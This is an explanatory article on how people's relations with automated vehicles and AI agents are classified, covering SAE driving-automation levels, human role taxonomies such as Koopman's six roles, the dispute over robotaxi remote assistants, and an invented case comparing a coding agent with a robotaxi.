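# Classifying how people relate to automated vehicles and AI agents

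## Automated vehicles, AI agents and why their relations with people are classified

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose system performs part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model combined with software that lets it plan, remember, use tools and act towards a goal with limited supervision. Both do work that people used to do, but people still have to watch, approve, ride along or move out of the way. Researchers, engineers and regulators sort these relations into categories. Most of the categories come from work on vehicles, robots and ordinary computers, and researchers have applied them to AI agents since about 2023.

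The definition of an automated vehicle covers very different machines. General Motors and Ford sell cars that steer and hold their speed while the driver stays alert and ready to take over. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel.

The definition of an AI agent is less settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no widely accepted definition. Large developers also differ in what they emphasize. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own steps and tool use. A program whose model chooses every step but waits for a person's consent before each one easily fits Anthropic's definition, but fits OpenAI's only on a loose reading.

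There is more agreement about how an agent is built. Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026), in *Relational Archetypes*, describe an agent as a general-purpose model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that supplies reasoning routines, memory and access to tools. Scaffolding lets a model repair a program, for example, rather than only describe how to repair it. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model returns text, some of which specifies a tool and what to do with it. The software carries out the request, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or a limit is reached.

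### Automation, autonomy, agency and capability

Writers on both kinds of system use these four words loosely, which causes much confusion. Automation means only that a machine performs a function that a person would otherwise perform, whether or not anyone supervises the machine.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever issues the initial request, and may be another AI agent. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes the specialist's user. Feng et al. define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny that machines have intentions, and use "intention" broadly to mean whatever prompts an action.

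Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has low agency because it cannot browse the web or change a file. But it may have high autonomy, running all day in the background of an application and working through large volumes of sums with nobody checking. They compare it with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback, which has more agency and less autonomy. The distinction matters in practice because high autonomy and high agency call for different precautions. A worried operator of the calculator agent would have somebody check samples of its output. For the agent with many tools, the obvious precaution is to remove some of them.

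Capability is how well a system performs, usually as measured by benchmarks. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. For example, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They concede that capability may influence autonomy. There is little benefit in leaving an agent alone with work it usually gets wrong. Still, on their account, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has and can be asked to justify that choice.

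The definition also refers to design, which can differ from practice. If a developer builds an agent to wait for approval and its user approves everything unread, the agent's autonomy is unchanged by the definition, even though the user is no longer supervising it.

### What a classification is for

Designers can use categories to decide which controls to build. Feng and colleagues assign different controls to different user roles. A user who works alongside an agent can take over its work at any moment, while a user whom the agent simply consults may only be able to pause it and send it messages. A developer therefore needs to decide which role the user will have before deciding whether the product needs a takeover button.

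Users can also learn from the same category what the designer expects of them, and the evidence suggests that users of agents often do not know. Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what the agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to type an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that many drivers of partly automated cars, by contrast, trust the technology too much, and that the monotony of supervising it wears down their attention.

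Classification is also necessary for measurement. In US crash reports for 2021 to 2024, the IIHS researchers found 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. In 64 of them the car was driving with nobody at the wheel; in the rest, a person was supervising. A crash rate for driverless operation has to be calculated from the 64 crashes and the miles driven without a person at the wheel. Waymo publishes those miles voluntarily. Other companies do not, and US rules do not require them to report their mileage or whether a human driver was present, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their driverless cars crash. Lassiter and Bent describe a similar problem in research on agents, where "agent" may mean a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts over time, and each of these needs a different test.

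Another purpose of classification is to help assign blame. Lorente and colleagues describe responsibility and control as shifting gradually from the human operator to the developer as a system operates more independently, and they expect gradations of autonomy to help allocate liability. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to developers to inform other developers and other agents how a given agent behaves. Such a certificate would serve several of these purposes at once, but it would record how an agent is meant to behave, and a court would also want to know what happened.

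### Four questions that the schemes answer

Some schemes divide a task into parts and record which parts the system performs and which remain with the person. The best known is the scale of driving automation from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. It has six steps, called levels, and divides the driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. An engineer can assign a level from the design of the system, without interviewing anyone. However, a level describes only the car and the person responsible for driving it, not other people on the street.

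Other schemes classify people by role, meaning what each person is expected to do in relation to the system. Feng and colleagues name five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A service may need more roles than that, as Waymo's accounts for teenagers show. According to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), a rider aged 13 to 17 orders the car and travels alone. A parent or guardian authorises the account, pays, and receives a link for following the trip live. If something goes wrong, a support team contacts the teenager and can bring the parent into the call. None of these people drives, but describing the service only by the fact that the system does all the driving would leave out most of what a parent would want to know.

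A scheme can also classify relations by whose goals the system serves and whose it obstructs. Lorente and colleagues take four such relations (cooperation, assistance, competition and confrontation) from earlier research on drivers and computers and extend them to six relational archetypes, which are recurring patterns of interaction between a person and an autonomous system, defined by influence, control and how their goals fit together. Their example is a vehicle that assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for work. The same vehicle on the same trip therefore fits two categories, depending on whose goals the classifier considers. The paper leaves open which people a classifier should consider and how much weight to give each person's goals, though much of the classification depends on these choices.

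The remaining question is what social relation people think they have with a system. People may treat the same program as a tool, an assistant, a teammate or a companion. Researchers cannot answer this question from design documents, so they have to ask people or watch them. Product names add to the confusion. Feng and colleagues find the "copilot" metaphor apt for agents with the least autonomy, where the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. In an aircraft, however, the copilot is a qualified colleague who can fly the plane, so a user who takes the word literally may expect more than the product offers.

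### Why vehicles supply so many of the categories

SAE International published its levels of driving automation in 2014, years before anyone was selling general-purpose agents, so writers on agents already had a vocabulary to borrow. Lorente and colleagues observe that these writers have mostly borrowed the idea of levels of autonomy, and argue that the comparison should go further. They add that an automated vehicle could technically count as a kind of agent.

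Automated vehicles have also been on public roads for years. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. According to Infobae, it now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, based on the state regulator's data, that there were 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 and that nearly half of the miles carried no passenger. On those miles, the car interacts mostly with other people on the road.

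The best reason to start from vehicles is that researchers have measured what happens to those people. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 68% fewer crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports larger reductions over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from its human benchmark, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and it adjusts the human figures upwards for unreported injury crashes. But it uses public crash reports and lists which ones, so others can repeat the calculation.

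Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a construction zone on 5 November and another incident the next day involved highway patrol vehicles. The department said it was dangerous for the cars to repeatedly enter zones where people were working, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them. A low average crash rate did not resolve the regulator's concern about people working in these zones.

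Lorente and colleagues value mixed traffic, in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, because it makes this kind of friction visible. They call the literature on the broader effects of people's interactions with agents underdeveloped, and they say their comparison depends on whether the parallel between automated vehicles and AI agents holds.

AI agents are no longer rare. The code-hosting platform GitHub found that agents started more than 40% of its pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which whoever runs the project can accept or refuse. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report, puts the September number at 110 million and reports that projects accepted 90% of the agent-started requests within two weeks, against about 86% of the others. These figures cover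 all of GitHub, including companies that accept their own agents' work on their own code, so they do not show that strangers welcome the changes.

### An invented case: a coding agent and a robotaxi

The following case is invented. It is based on two examples from Lorente and colleagues, a taxi driver and a coding agent that competes with junior developers.

A company sells accounting software that relies on open-source libraries, code that volunteers publish for anyone to use. It runs a coding agent to repair faults in them. One morning an engineer notices that a date-handling library misreads 29 February, types a one-sentence instruction and goes into a meeting. The agent finds the faulty function, edits three files, runs the tests and submits a pull request to the library. This is ordinary behaviour for the current generation of such agents, which, as Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure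 on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, explains, take instructions, work across several files, run tests and submit code for review. Five people have a stake in it:

- the engineer, who assigns the task and reads the result afterwards
- the company's administrator, who decides which projects the agent may work on and which of its actions need a person's approval
- the model's developer, a separate company that trained the underlying model and has never heard of the library
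- the volunteer maintainer, who looks after the library in her spare time and has to decide whether to accept the change
- a junior programmer, who used to make these repairs and was learning the trade by making them.

The counterpart is a robotaxi crossing a city with nobody at the wheel. A delivery van blocks its lane, and the car stops, sends a request for guidance and then pulls out around the van. Here there are four people:

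- the rider, who chose the destination and can ask the car to pull over
- the remote assistant, an employee in an operations centre who answers the car's request but does not steer
- a human driver in the next lane, who has to make room
- a taxi driver, who would otherwise have had the fare.

The two lists match only roughly. The rider and the engineer both ask for something and leave the system to do it, and the taxi driver and the junior programmer both lose work to it. Neither the maintainer nor the driver in the next lane chose to deal with the system, but only the maintainer can refuse, by rejecting the change.

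The relations within each list differ just as much. The coding agent's pull request saves the engineer a morning, but it means an hour of unpaid checking for the maintainer and one less chance to practise for the junior programmer. The label "assistant" would fit the agent's relation to the engineer but would be misleading if applied to its relation to the maintainer. A category therefore has to apply to a person–system pair, which is one person and one system taken together. The coding agent alone belongs to five such pairs.

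## Listing the people involved and the role each one holds

A practical way to list the people for classifying person–system pairs is to follow a single task from start to finish and write down everyone who starts it, can change or stop it, answers a request from the system, keeps the system running, or has to react to what the system does. This turns up people who are easy to forget. The earlier list of four people around the robotaxi, for example, left out the driver of the delivery van and whoever charged and cleaned the car overnight.

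Each person then needs a role. Several lists of roles already exist, but they were made for different purposes, so each omits someone that another includes.

### Roles around a robot

*Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (Scholtz, 2002) expands three earlier roles in robotics into five. A supervisor monitors the robot and passes any intervention to the right person. An operator adjusts the robot's control settings, changes its behaviour or drives it remotely. A mechanic works on physical parts such as the camera. A teammate works with the robot and can give it commands that do not change the overall plan. A bystander shares the robot's space without dealing with it, and so needs some idea of what it will do. *A Taxonomy for Characterizing Modes of Interactions in Goal-driven, Human-robot Teams* (Parashar, Sanneman and colleagues, 2020) calls the teammate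 a "peer".

Scholtz wanted to know what information each person needs. The test case was a vehicle driving itself through a city under a remote supervisor. The supervisor is much like a driving coach, who can pay less attention as the student improves and give guidance only when there may be a problem. Scholtz planned to check whether a display kept the supervisor well enough informed by freezing a simulated drive, blanking the screen and asking questions such as whether there was a car to the left. A supervisor, operator or mechanic would have a display of this kind, but a teammate might not and a bystander certainly would not.

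Parashar and colleagues report that other researchers later added an "information consumer" and a "mentor" to the list, and they describe the mentor role as specific to robots. They also note that most observations come from settings where the person and the robot keep the same roles throughout. In many teams, people change roles during the work.

Bystanders have received less attention than the other roles. *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), a workshop proposal on human–robot interaction, attributes this to the field's reliance on laboratory studies. It introduces the term "incidentally copresent persons" for people who happen to be near a robot but did not seek it out. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) distinguish them from primary users, who are often customers, and also list passers-by and bystanders. These people can briefly do an operator's work without being assigned it. *Peek into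 the 'White-Box'* (2025) notes that when a robot in the street needs help, someone who had no intention of dealing with it may end up assisting it.

### User roles in the SAE standard

The standard that contains the levels of driving automation, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also defines five roles for human users:

- A driver performs part or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time. A remote driver does so without sitting at the vehicle's controls.
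- A passenger rides in the vehicle and has no part in operating it.
- A fallback-ready user does not drive while the system is driving, but has to be able to take over when the system requests it or when something has obviously failed.
- A driverless operation dispatcher sends out a vehicle that has no driver.
- A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation that its system cannot manage.

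A role here is what the system's design requires of a person. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver but is neglecting that role. The roles do not overlap, but one person can hold several in turn. Someone in the driver's seat of a car that drives itself only on freeways is a driver on the way to the freeway, a passenger on it, and a driver again after leaving it.

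Where someone sits does not alone determine their role. Some cars park themselves while a person holds down a button on the key and watches for obstacles. That person is a remote driver, even in the back seat, because they are responsible for watching the surroundings and releasing the button stops the car.

The distinction between a remote driver and a remote assistant matters most for robotaxis. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates, and can overrule the system. A remote assistant supplies information and leaves the driving to the system. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another, the assistant gives the car a new path around roadworks. Under the standard, the system performs the whole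 driving task in both examples.

All five roles in the standard belong to users of the vehicle. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign appears only as an example of someone who is not a remote driver. In the robotaxi case, the rider is a passenger and the employee in the operations centre is a remote assistant. The human driver in the next lane and the taxi driver have no role.

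### Six roles, on site or remote

In July 2026, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, published a broader list in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. It covers "embodied" AI, meaning AI that operates physical equipment. Koopman argues that the usual question about robotaxi staff, whether they are "drivers" or "assistants", ignores most of what they do. He proposes six roles, each of which a person can perform on site or remotely.

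| Role | What the person does | On site | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one aspect of the equipment | Driver steering a conventional car | Driver steering over a data link |
| Supervisor | Watches the system and intervenes without waiting for a request | Driver of a car with lane-following switched on | Employee watching over a data link, with a stop button |
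| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a proposed action | Person in the car who confirms a lane change | Assistant who identifies a traffic light as red or green |
| Responder | Deals with an incident that the system cannot handle | Crew that travels to a stuck car | Employee who plans how to free a stuck car |
| Standby | Stays available to take on another role | Crew waiting for a call | Pool of staff in an operations centre |
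| Maintainer | Keeps the equipment fit for use | Depot staff who charge, clean and repair cars | Technician who diagnoses a fault during a trip |

Supervisors and deciders are easy to confuse because both may sit in front of the same screen and do nothing for long periods. Koopman separates them by whether the person or the system is responsible for detecting a problem. A supervisor has to keep watching for problems and step in, while a decider can look away until the system detects a problem and sends a request.

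The test also shows that when a company employs only deciders, nobody has the job of noticing problems that the system misses, and the system sends no request for help with them. In an earlier interview for AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman described this danger as a car that should have called for help but is "driving confused without realizing it".

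A decider gets a specific question, such as whether the light is red or green, or a plan to approve, while a responder gets a more open request that amounts to "what do I do now?" and has to work out a solution. Responding can be harder and more dangerous than the other work. After a crash, for example, a responder may need to determine whether somebody is trapped under a car that has no sensors underneath and whose other sensors may be damaged.

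Koopman treats standby as a separate role because people on call have to stay alert enough to respond in time. But he limits how much blame they bear, since the company decides how many staff to employ and how fast they must work.

His roles do not depend on SAE levels. A Level 4 car by definition needs no human driver within its operating domain, but the same car may have an operator during testing, a decider when it meets a strange object and a responder after a collision. He also allows one person to hold several roles, with a separate responsibility for each.

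Some words change meaning from one list to another. Scholtz's supervisor hands an intervention to someone else, while Koopman's intervenes personally. SAE International uses "supervise" only for what a driver does with a Level 1 or 2 feature, and avoids "operator". Comparing job titles across companies therefore requires checking what each person has to do.

### The dispute over remote assistants

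On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) to ask about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its assistants are in the Philippines. Markey is concerned, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), that remote staff, some of them overseas, could put safety, national security and privacy at risk.

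Waymo answered that its assistants give advice but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. Only its Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the number of assistants on duty worldwide, including that team, as about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. Even if many of the cars are parked at any given time, so few people could hardly watch the rest continuously. On Koopman's test, then, most of these assistants are deciders, and Waymo has good grounds for denying that they supervise the cars. Members of the Event Response Team are responders.

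The industry's broader position draws on SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), written by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop the technology. It describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". Koopman quotes its statement that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT", the standard's abbreviation for the driving task.

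Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, gave AutoVision News the example of a lane blocked by construction equipment, with temporary lines leading onto the shoulder, where cars may not normally drive. The car sends its sensor data to an assistant, who confirms that the car may follow the lines. The article calls this work non-safety-critical because the assistant is not supposed to notice danger and intervene. The best argument for this view is that the car can stay safe without an answer. Engineers design it to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside, when it meets something it cannot handle. On this view, the assistant saves the company the time and cost of sending someone out to a stuck car.

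Koopman replies that the system would have no reason to send a request unless the answer could change what the car does. A wrong answer can therefore cause a crash, and the person giving it has a duty to take care. He also argues that recognising an object or reading a traffic light is part of the driving task.

The SAE standard partly supports him on this last point, because it includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects in the driving task, and the assistant who identifies the empty bag is classifying an object. A defender of the industry could answer that the car has already stopped, so the assistant is not driving in real time, and that the system continues to monitor the road after it receives the advice. This reasonably explains why the assistant is not a driver, but it does not explain why a mistake about the bag would have no bearing on safety.

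All seven companies also told Senator Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Even a filter that works well can reject only advice that the system recognises as dangerous. A car might reject advice to drive into a pedestrian it can detect, but if it requests help because it cannot tell whether a light is red, it may have little information to check the answer against.

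When the consortium's document was new, Koopman called it "useful and timely" and told AutoVision News that under it "the vehicle itself retains full responsibility for safe operation". He was describing the document, but that is hard to reconcile with his present view that calling the computer "responsible" is disingenuous. Even so, his later argument is stronger, because the industry has not shown that assistants' answers cannot create danger, even though it has shown that assistants need not watch for it.

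Part of the disagreement is about words. "Safety-critical" can mean intervening to prevent an imminent crash, or making any decision that could lead to one. The British standards body's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) distinguishes these meanings by excluding "immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance but listing safety among the things remote assistance supports. International regulatory terminology is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to treat "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as equivalent, replacing a note that a UN working group could not agree on definitions.

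Companies and regulators already care how well assistants do this work. Waymo requires them to hold driving licences, reviews their driving history and tests them for drugs and colour blindness. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that California's rules for driverless vehicles, in force from 1 July 2026, include new training standards for employees who help with remote operations. In August 2026 the AVSC issued guidance on training, qualifying and assessing assistants in *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (SAE International, 2026).

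Senator Markey also wants federal standards for remote assistance. His office argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs stricter safeguards for that assistance than one with a human backup. It also found that companies tolerate different delays in the connection between car and assistant. It announced a bill that would cover those delays, where assistants work, their qualifications and what companies must report.

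### The parties to an agent deployment

Waymo both develops its driving system and runs the cars. With AI agents, separate companies often do these jobs. A developer trains the model, a deploying company connects the agent to files and accounts and sets its permissions, and a user gives it a task. Third parties deal with the results without having chosen the agent. Other agents may also give it work or accept work from it.

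Suppose the accounting company's coding agent asks a second agent to run the tests. By Feng and colleagues' definition, the coding agent is then the testing agent's user, not the engineer whose instruction started the work. If the testing agent asks the coding agent which version of the library to test, it does not become a user itself, because Feng et al. explicitly exclude such follow-up questions.

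On a strict reading, the same applies to the volunteer maintainer. If she comments on the pull request that a function needs a clearer name and the agent renames it, the agent is acting on her instruction. But she is not its user, because the engineer made the initial request.

The company's administrator is not a user either, because he never gives the agent a task, but he decides which projects it can access. Feng et al.'s five roles all belong to the user, so here they describe only the engineer. A full list has to include the deploying company's staff separately, and the administrator may have more control over the agent than the user does.

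### Applying the test to the invented case

Koopman designed his scheme for physical equipment, and the distinction between on-site and remote work means little for a coding agent. But one can still ask whose job it is to notice a problem.

The engineer types an instruction and goes into a meeting. Nobody expects the engineer to watch the agent during that time, so the engineer is not a supervisor. If the agent pauses for a decision on whether 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, should produce an error, the engineer becomes a decider. If the engineer reads the result after the meeting and finds a serious fault, the engineer becomes a responder, because the pull request has already gone out and the fault is now an incident.

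The administrator can hold two roles at once. If the agent needs his approval before contacting a project for the first time, he is a decider for those requests and can do other work until one arrives. If the company also expects him to follow the agent's activity log and stop the agent if it floods a project with pull requests, he is also a supervisor, because the agent will not send him a request about that. He then cannot do other work without neglecting his job. His entry should list both roles, because an employer who works out how many agents he can handle from the number of approval requests alone will leave him too little time to supervise them.

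The volunteer maintainer looks after the library, not the agent, so she is not a maintainer in Koopman's sense. She is more like a decider, because she accepts or rejects requests as they arrive. But Koopman's roles are tasks that someone has assigned to a person, and the accounting company has no authority to assign her anything. She is a third party who may end up doing checks that the company could have given to its own staff.

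The role of the robotaxi's remote assistant depends on the request. If the car proposes to cross the centre line and pass the van, the assistant who approves this is a decider. If the car reports only that it is stuck, the assistant has to find a way out and is a responder. The same employee might hold both roles within a few minutes, for example by approving the manoeuvre and then, if the car scrapes the van, talking to the van's driver and the police.

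The taxi driver and the junior programmer are on the lists because the system's work affects theirs. They have no role in any of these schemes because they have no tasks to perform for the system.

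## Levels of automation in vehicles: who does which part of the driving

A level of automation describes how a system and a person divide a task, starting with the system's share, whereas a role describes one person's job. Engineers were using levels long before anyone sold an automated car, and the idea goes back to 1970s research on underwater vehicles.

### Ten steps for undersea work

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, to find and recover objects. No robot of the time could do such work alone, so the practical question was how much of it a computer could take over. They set out ten possible answers. Later researchers usually word them like this:

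1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and the computer determines whether to inform the person.
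10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The biggest change comes between steps 5 and 6. If the person falls asleep, the work stops at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6. From step 7 onwards, the person cannot prevent an action, and the steps differ mainly in what the person finds out about it.

The scale works well for a single decision. When the invented robotaxi meets the delivery van, it might propose a path around the van and wait for the remote assistant's approval, which is step 5. If it could instead pull out after ten seconds unless the assistant objected, that would be step 6. But the scale doesn't cover who noticed the van or who worked out that it was parked rather than waiting at a light.

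### A separate level for each stage

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens observed in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* that the ten steps mainly concern deciding and acting. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

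A single scale of automation would probably put both a blind-spot warning and conventional cruise control near the bottom, although they automate opposite ends of the driving task. A blind-spot warning gathers information about the next lane and analyses whether a vehicle is in the way, but the driver decides whether to change lanes and turns the wheel. Conventional cruise control gathers no information about the road and does not choose the speed, but it works the accelerator for as long as it is on.

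The difference matters because the two features fail in different ways. A driver who relies too much on the warning may stop looking over their shoulder and miss a motorcycle that the sensor also missed. A driver who forgets about the cruise control may run into slower traffic. Better sensors would help detect the motorcycle, but conventional cruise control has no sensors facing the road.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose how much to automate each stage. A designer would first ask how automation affects the person's workload, awareness of the situation, trust and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The researchers accepted a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information if it was reliable, but advised more caution about automating decisions where a mistake could have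 very serious consequences.

The drawback is that even five levels for each of the four stages would give 625 possible combinations, too many for an owner's manual or a regulation. The vehicle industry chose a single number instead.

### The SAE standard

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a set of levels of driving automation in 2013. SAE International adopted most of it, added a sixth level for full automation and wrote supporting definitions.

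SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes the main changes in the 2021 edition as a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, trace how successive editions reflected what the industry was learning. For example, earlier editions allowed vehicles designed to run without a driver only at Levels 4 and 5, while the 2021 edition also allows them at Level 3 if a remote person is ready to take over.

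The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent document. Its catalogue still lists the 2021 edition, produced with SAE International, as the published version. ISO has marked the document for revision, and the two organizations began a joint project to write its successor in August 2023.

SAE International's definition of the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to leave, so a robotaxi's rider can choose where to go without doing any of the driving.

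A system also has to perform its part of the driving on a sustained basis, both between events on the road and during them. This excludes automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only for a moment, and conventional cruise control, which does not respond to traffic. A car with only a blind-spot warning and conventional cruise control is therefore at Level 0.

### Assigning a level

The standard's criteria can be put as four questions about a feature, meaning one function of the driving system, such as automated parking:

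1. **Who steers and controls speed?** If the driver does both, the feature is Level 0. If the system does one of them, it is Level 1. If the system does both at the same time, continue.
2. **Who watches the road and responds?** If the driver has to complete this work, the feature is Level 2. If the system does all of it, continue.
3. **Who provides the fallback?** The fallback is what happens, and who acts, when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. If the system relies on a person for this, even only sometimes, the feature is Level 3. If the system can always do it, continue.
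4. **Is the operating domain limited?** The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If it is limited, the feature is Level 4. If the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could, it is Level 5.

A car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, is at Level 2 when both are switched on. The system steers and controls speed. It also detects some things, such as lane markings and the vehicle ahead, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to watch for them. If the driver switches off lane centring, the system controls only speed, and the car is at Level 1.

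The second feature drives in traffic jams on freeways and hands back control when the jam clears. It steers, controls speed and watches the road, so the driver can look away. If it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so. The person then steers around the crash. The feature is Level 3 because it relies on that person to take over.

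Some traffic-jam systems can pull onto the shoulder by themselves if there is one and it is clear. They are not Level 4, because they still need a person where there is no shoulder. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed.

The robotaxi in the invented case meets that requirement. If a fault stops it from continuing, it switches on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and calls for help. The rider does not have to do anything. The robotaxi operates only within a mapped part of the city, so it is Level 4.

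| | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control | Traffic-jam system | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching and responding | Driver completes it | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Person ready to take over | System |
| Operating domain | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Level | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The robotaxi stays at the same level when the remote assistant suggests a path around the van, because the car still does all the driving. But if the company had designed the car to rely on an employee to take over the driving remotely after a fault, the car would be Level 3. Two robotaxis with nobody inside could therefore be at different levels, depending on what a remote employee has to do.

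The fourth question is needed only to separate Level 4 from Level 5, but the operating domain matters at every level from 1 to 4. SAE International acknowledges that the amount of work a system does is separate from the conditions in which it does it, and that the scale combines the two for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature needs both the level and the conditions, such as "Level 4 at low speed on a university campus".

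### The maker assigns the level

It is easy to mistake a level for a test result. SAE International states that no complete set of tests can establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns it according to how it designed the feature and what it expects of the user. For example:

- A robotaxi designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver sits at the wheel and supervises it.
- A Level 5 feature does not become Level 4 because it meets one road that it cannot manage.

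Classifying cars by what their makers designed them to do makes sense if the purpose is to tell people what to do. A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car could drive identically for an hour, but only the Level 3 driver could safely read a book, because that car is designed to monitor the road by itself and alert the driver when they need to take over. The Level 2 car might fail to recognise a stopped fire engine and give no warning.

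The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot easily check a system's level. A manufacturer could build a system that handles nearly every journey and still assign it Level 2 by instructing the driver to supervise it. This would be correct under the standard, because the driver would still have to watch the road. A difference in level between two products therefore reflects what their makers expect of drivers, which may be very different from what the products can do.

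### One car, several levels

A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so a car can change level several times during a trip. Someone might drive to the freeway without assistance (Level 0), turn on adaptive cruise control (Level 1), add lane centring (Level 2), let a traffic-jam system take over when traffic slows (Level 3) and leave the car to park itself at a shopping centre (Level 4).

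SAE International therefore advises against calling a vehicle "automated" or "autonomous". It recommends separate terms for a vehicle that has a Level 3 system and a vehicle that a Level 3 system is currently driving. "Automated vehicle" is still a convenient term for a whole class of machines, but to establish who was supposed to be watching the road at the time of a crash, an investigator needs to know which feature was on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), which covers vehicles over 10,000 pounds, also assigns levels to the feature in use.

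### Does a higher level mean a better car?

Critics object that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 encourages companies and the public to treat them as stages of progress toward Level 5, and to assume that a car has to pass through Level 3 to reach Level 4.

SAE International describes the levels as nominal, meaning that they name categories and do not rank merit, sophistication or order of deployment. It also rules out fractions such as "Level 2.5", because they would blur who is responsible for which part of the driving. The same reasoning applies to the marketing term "Level 2+".

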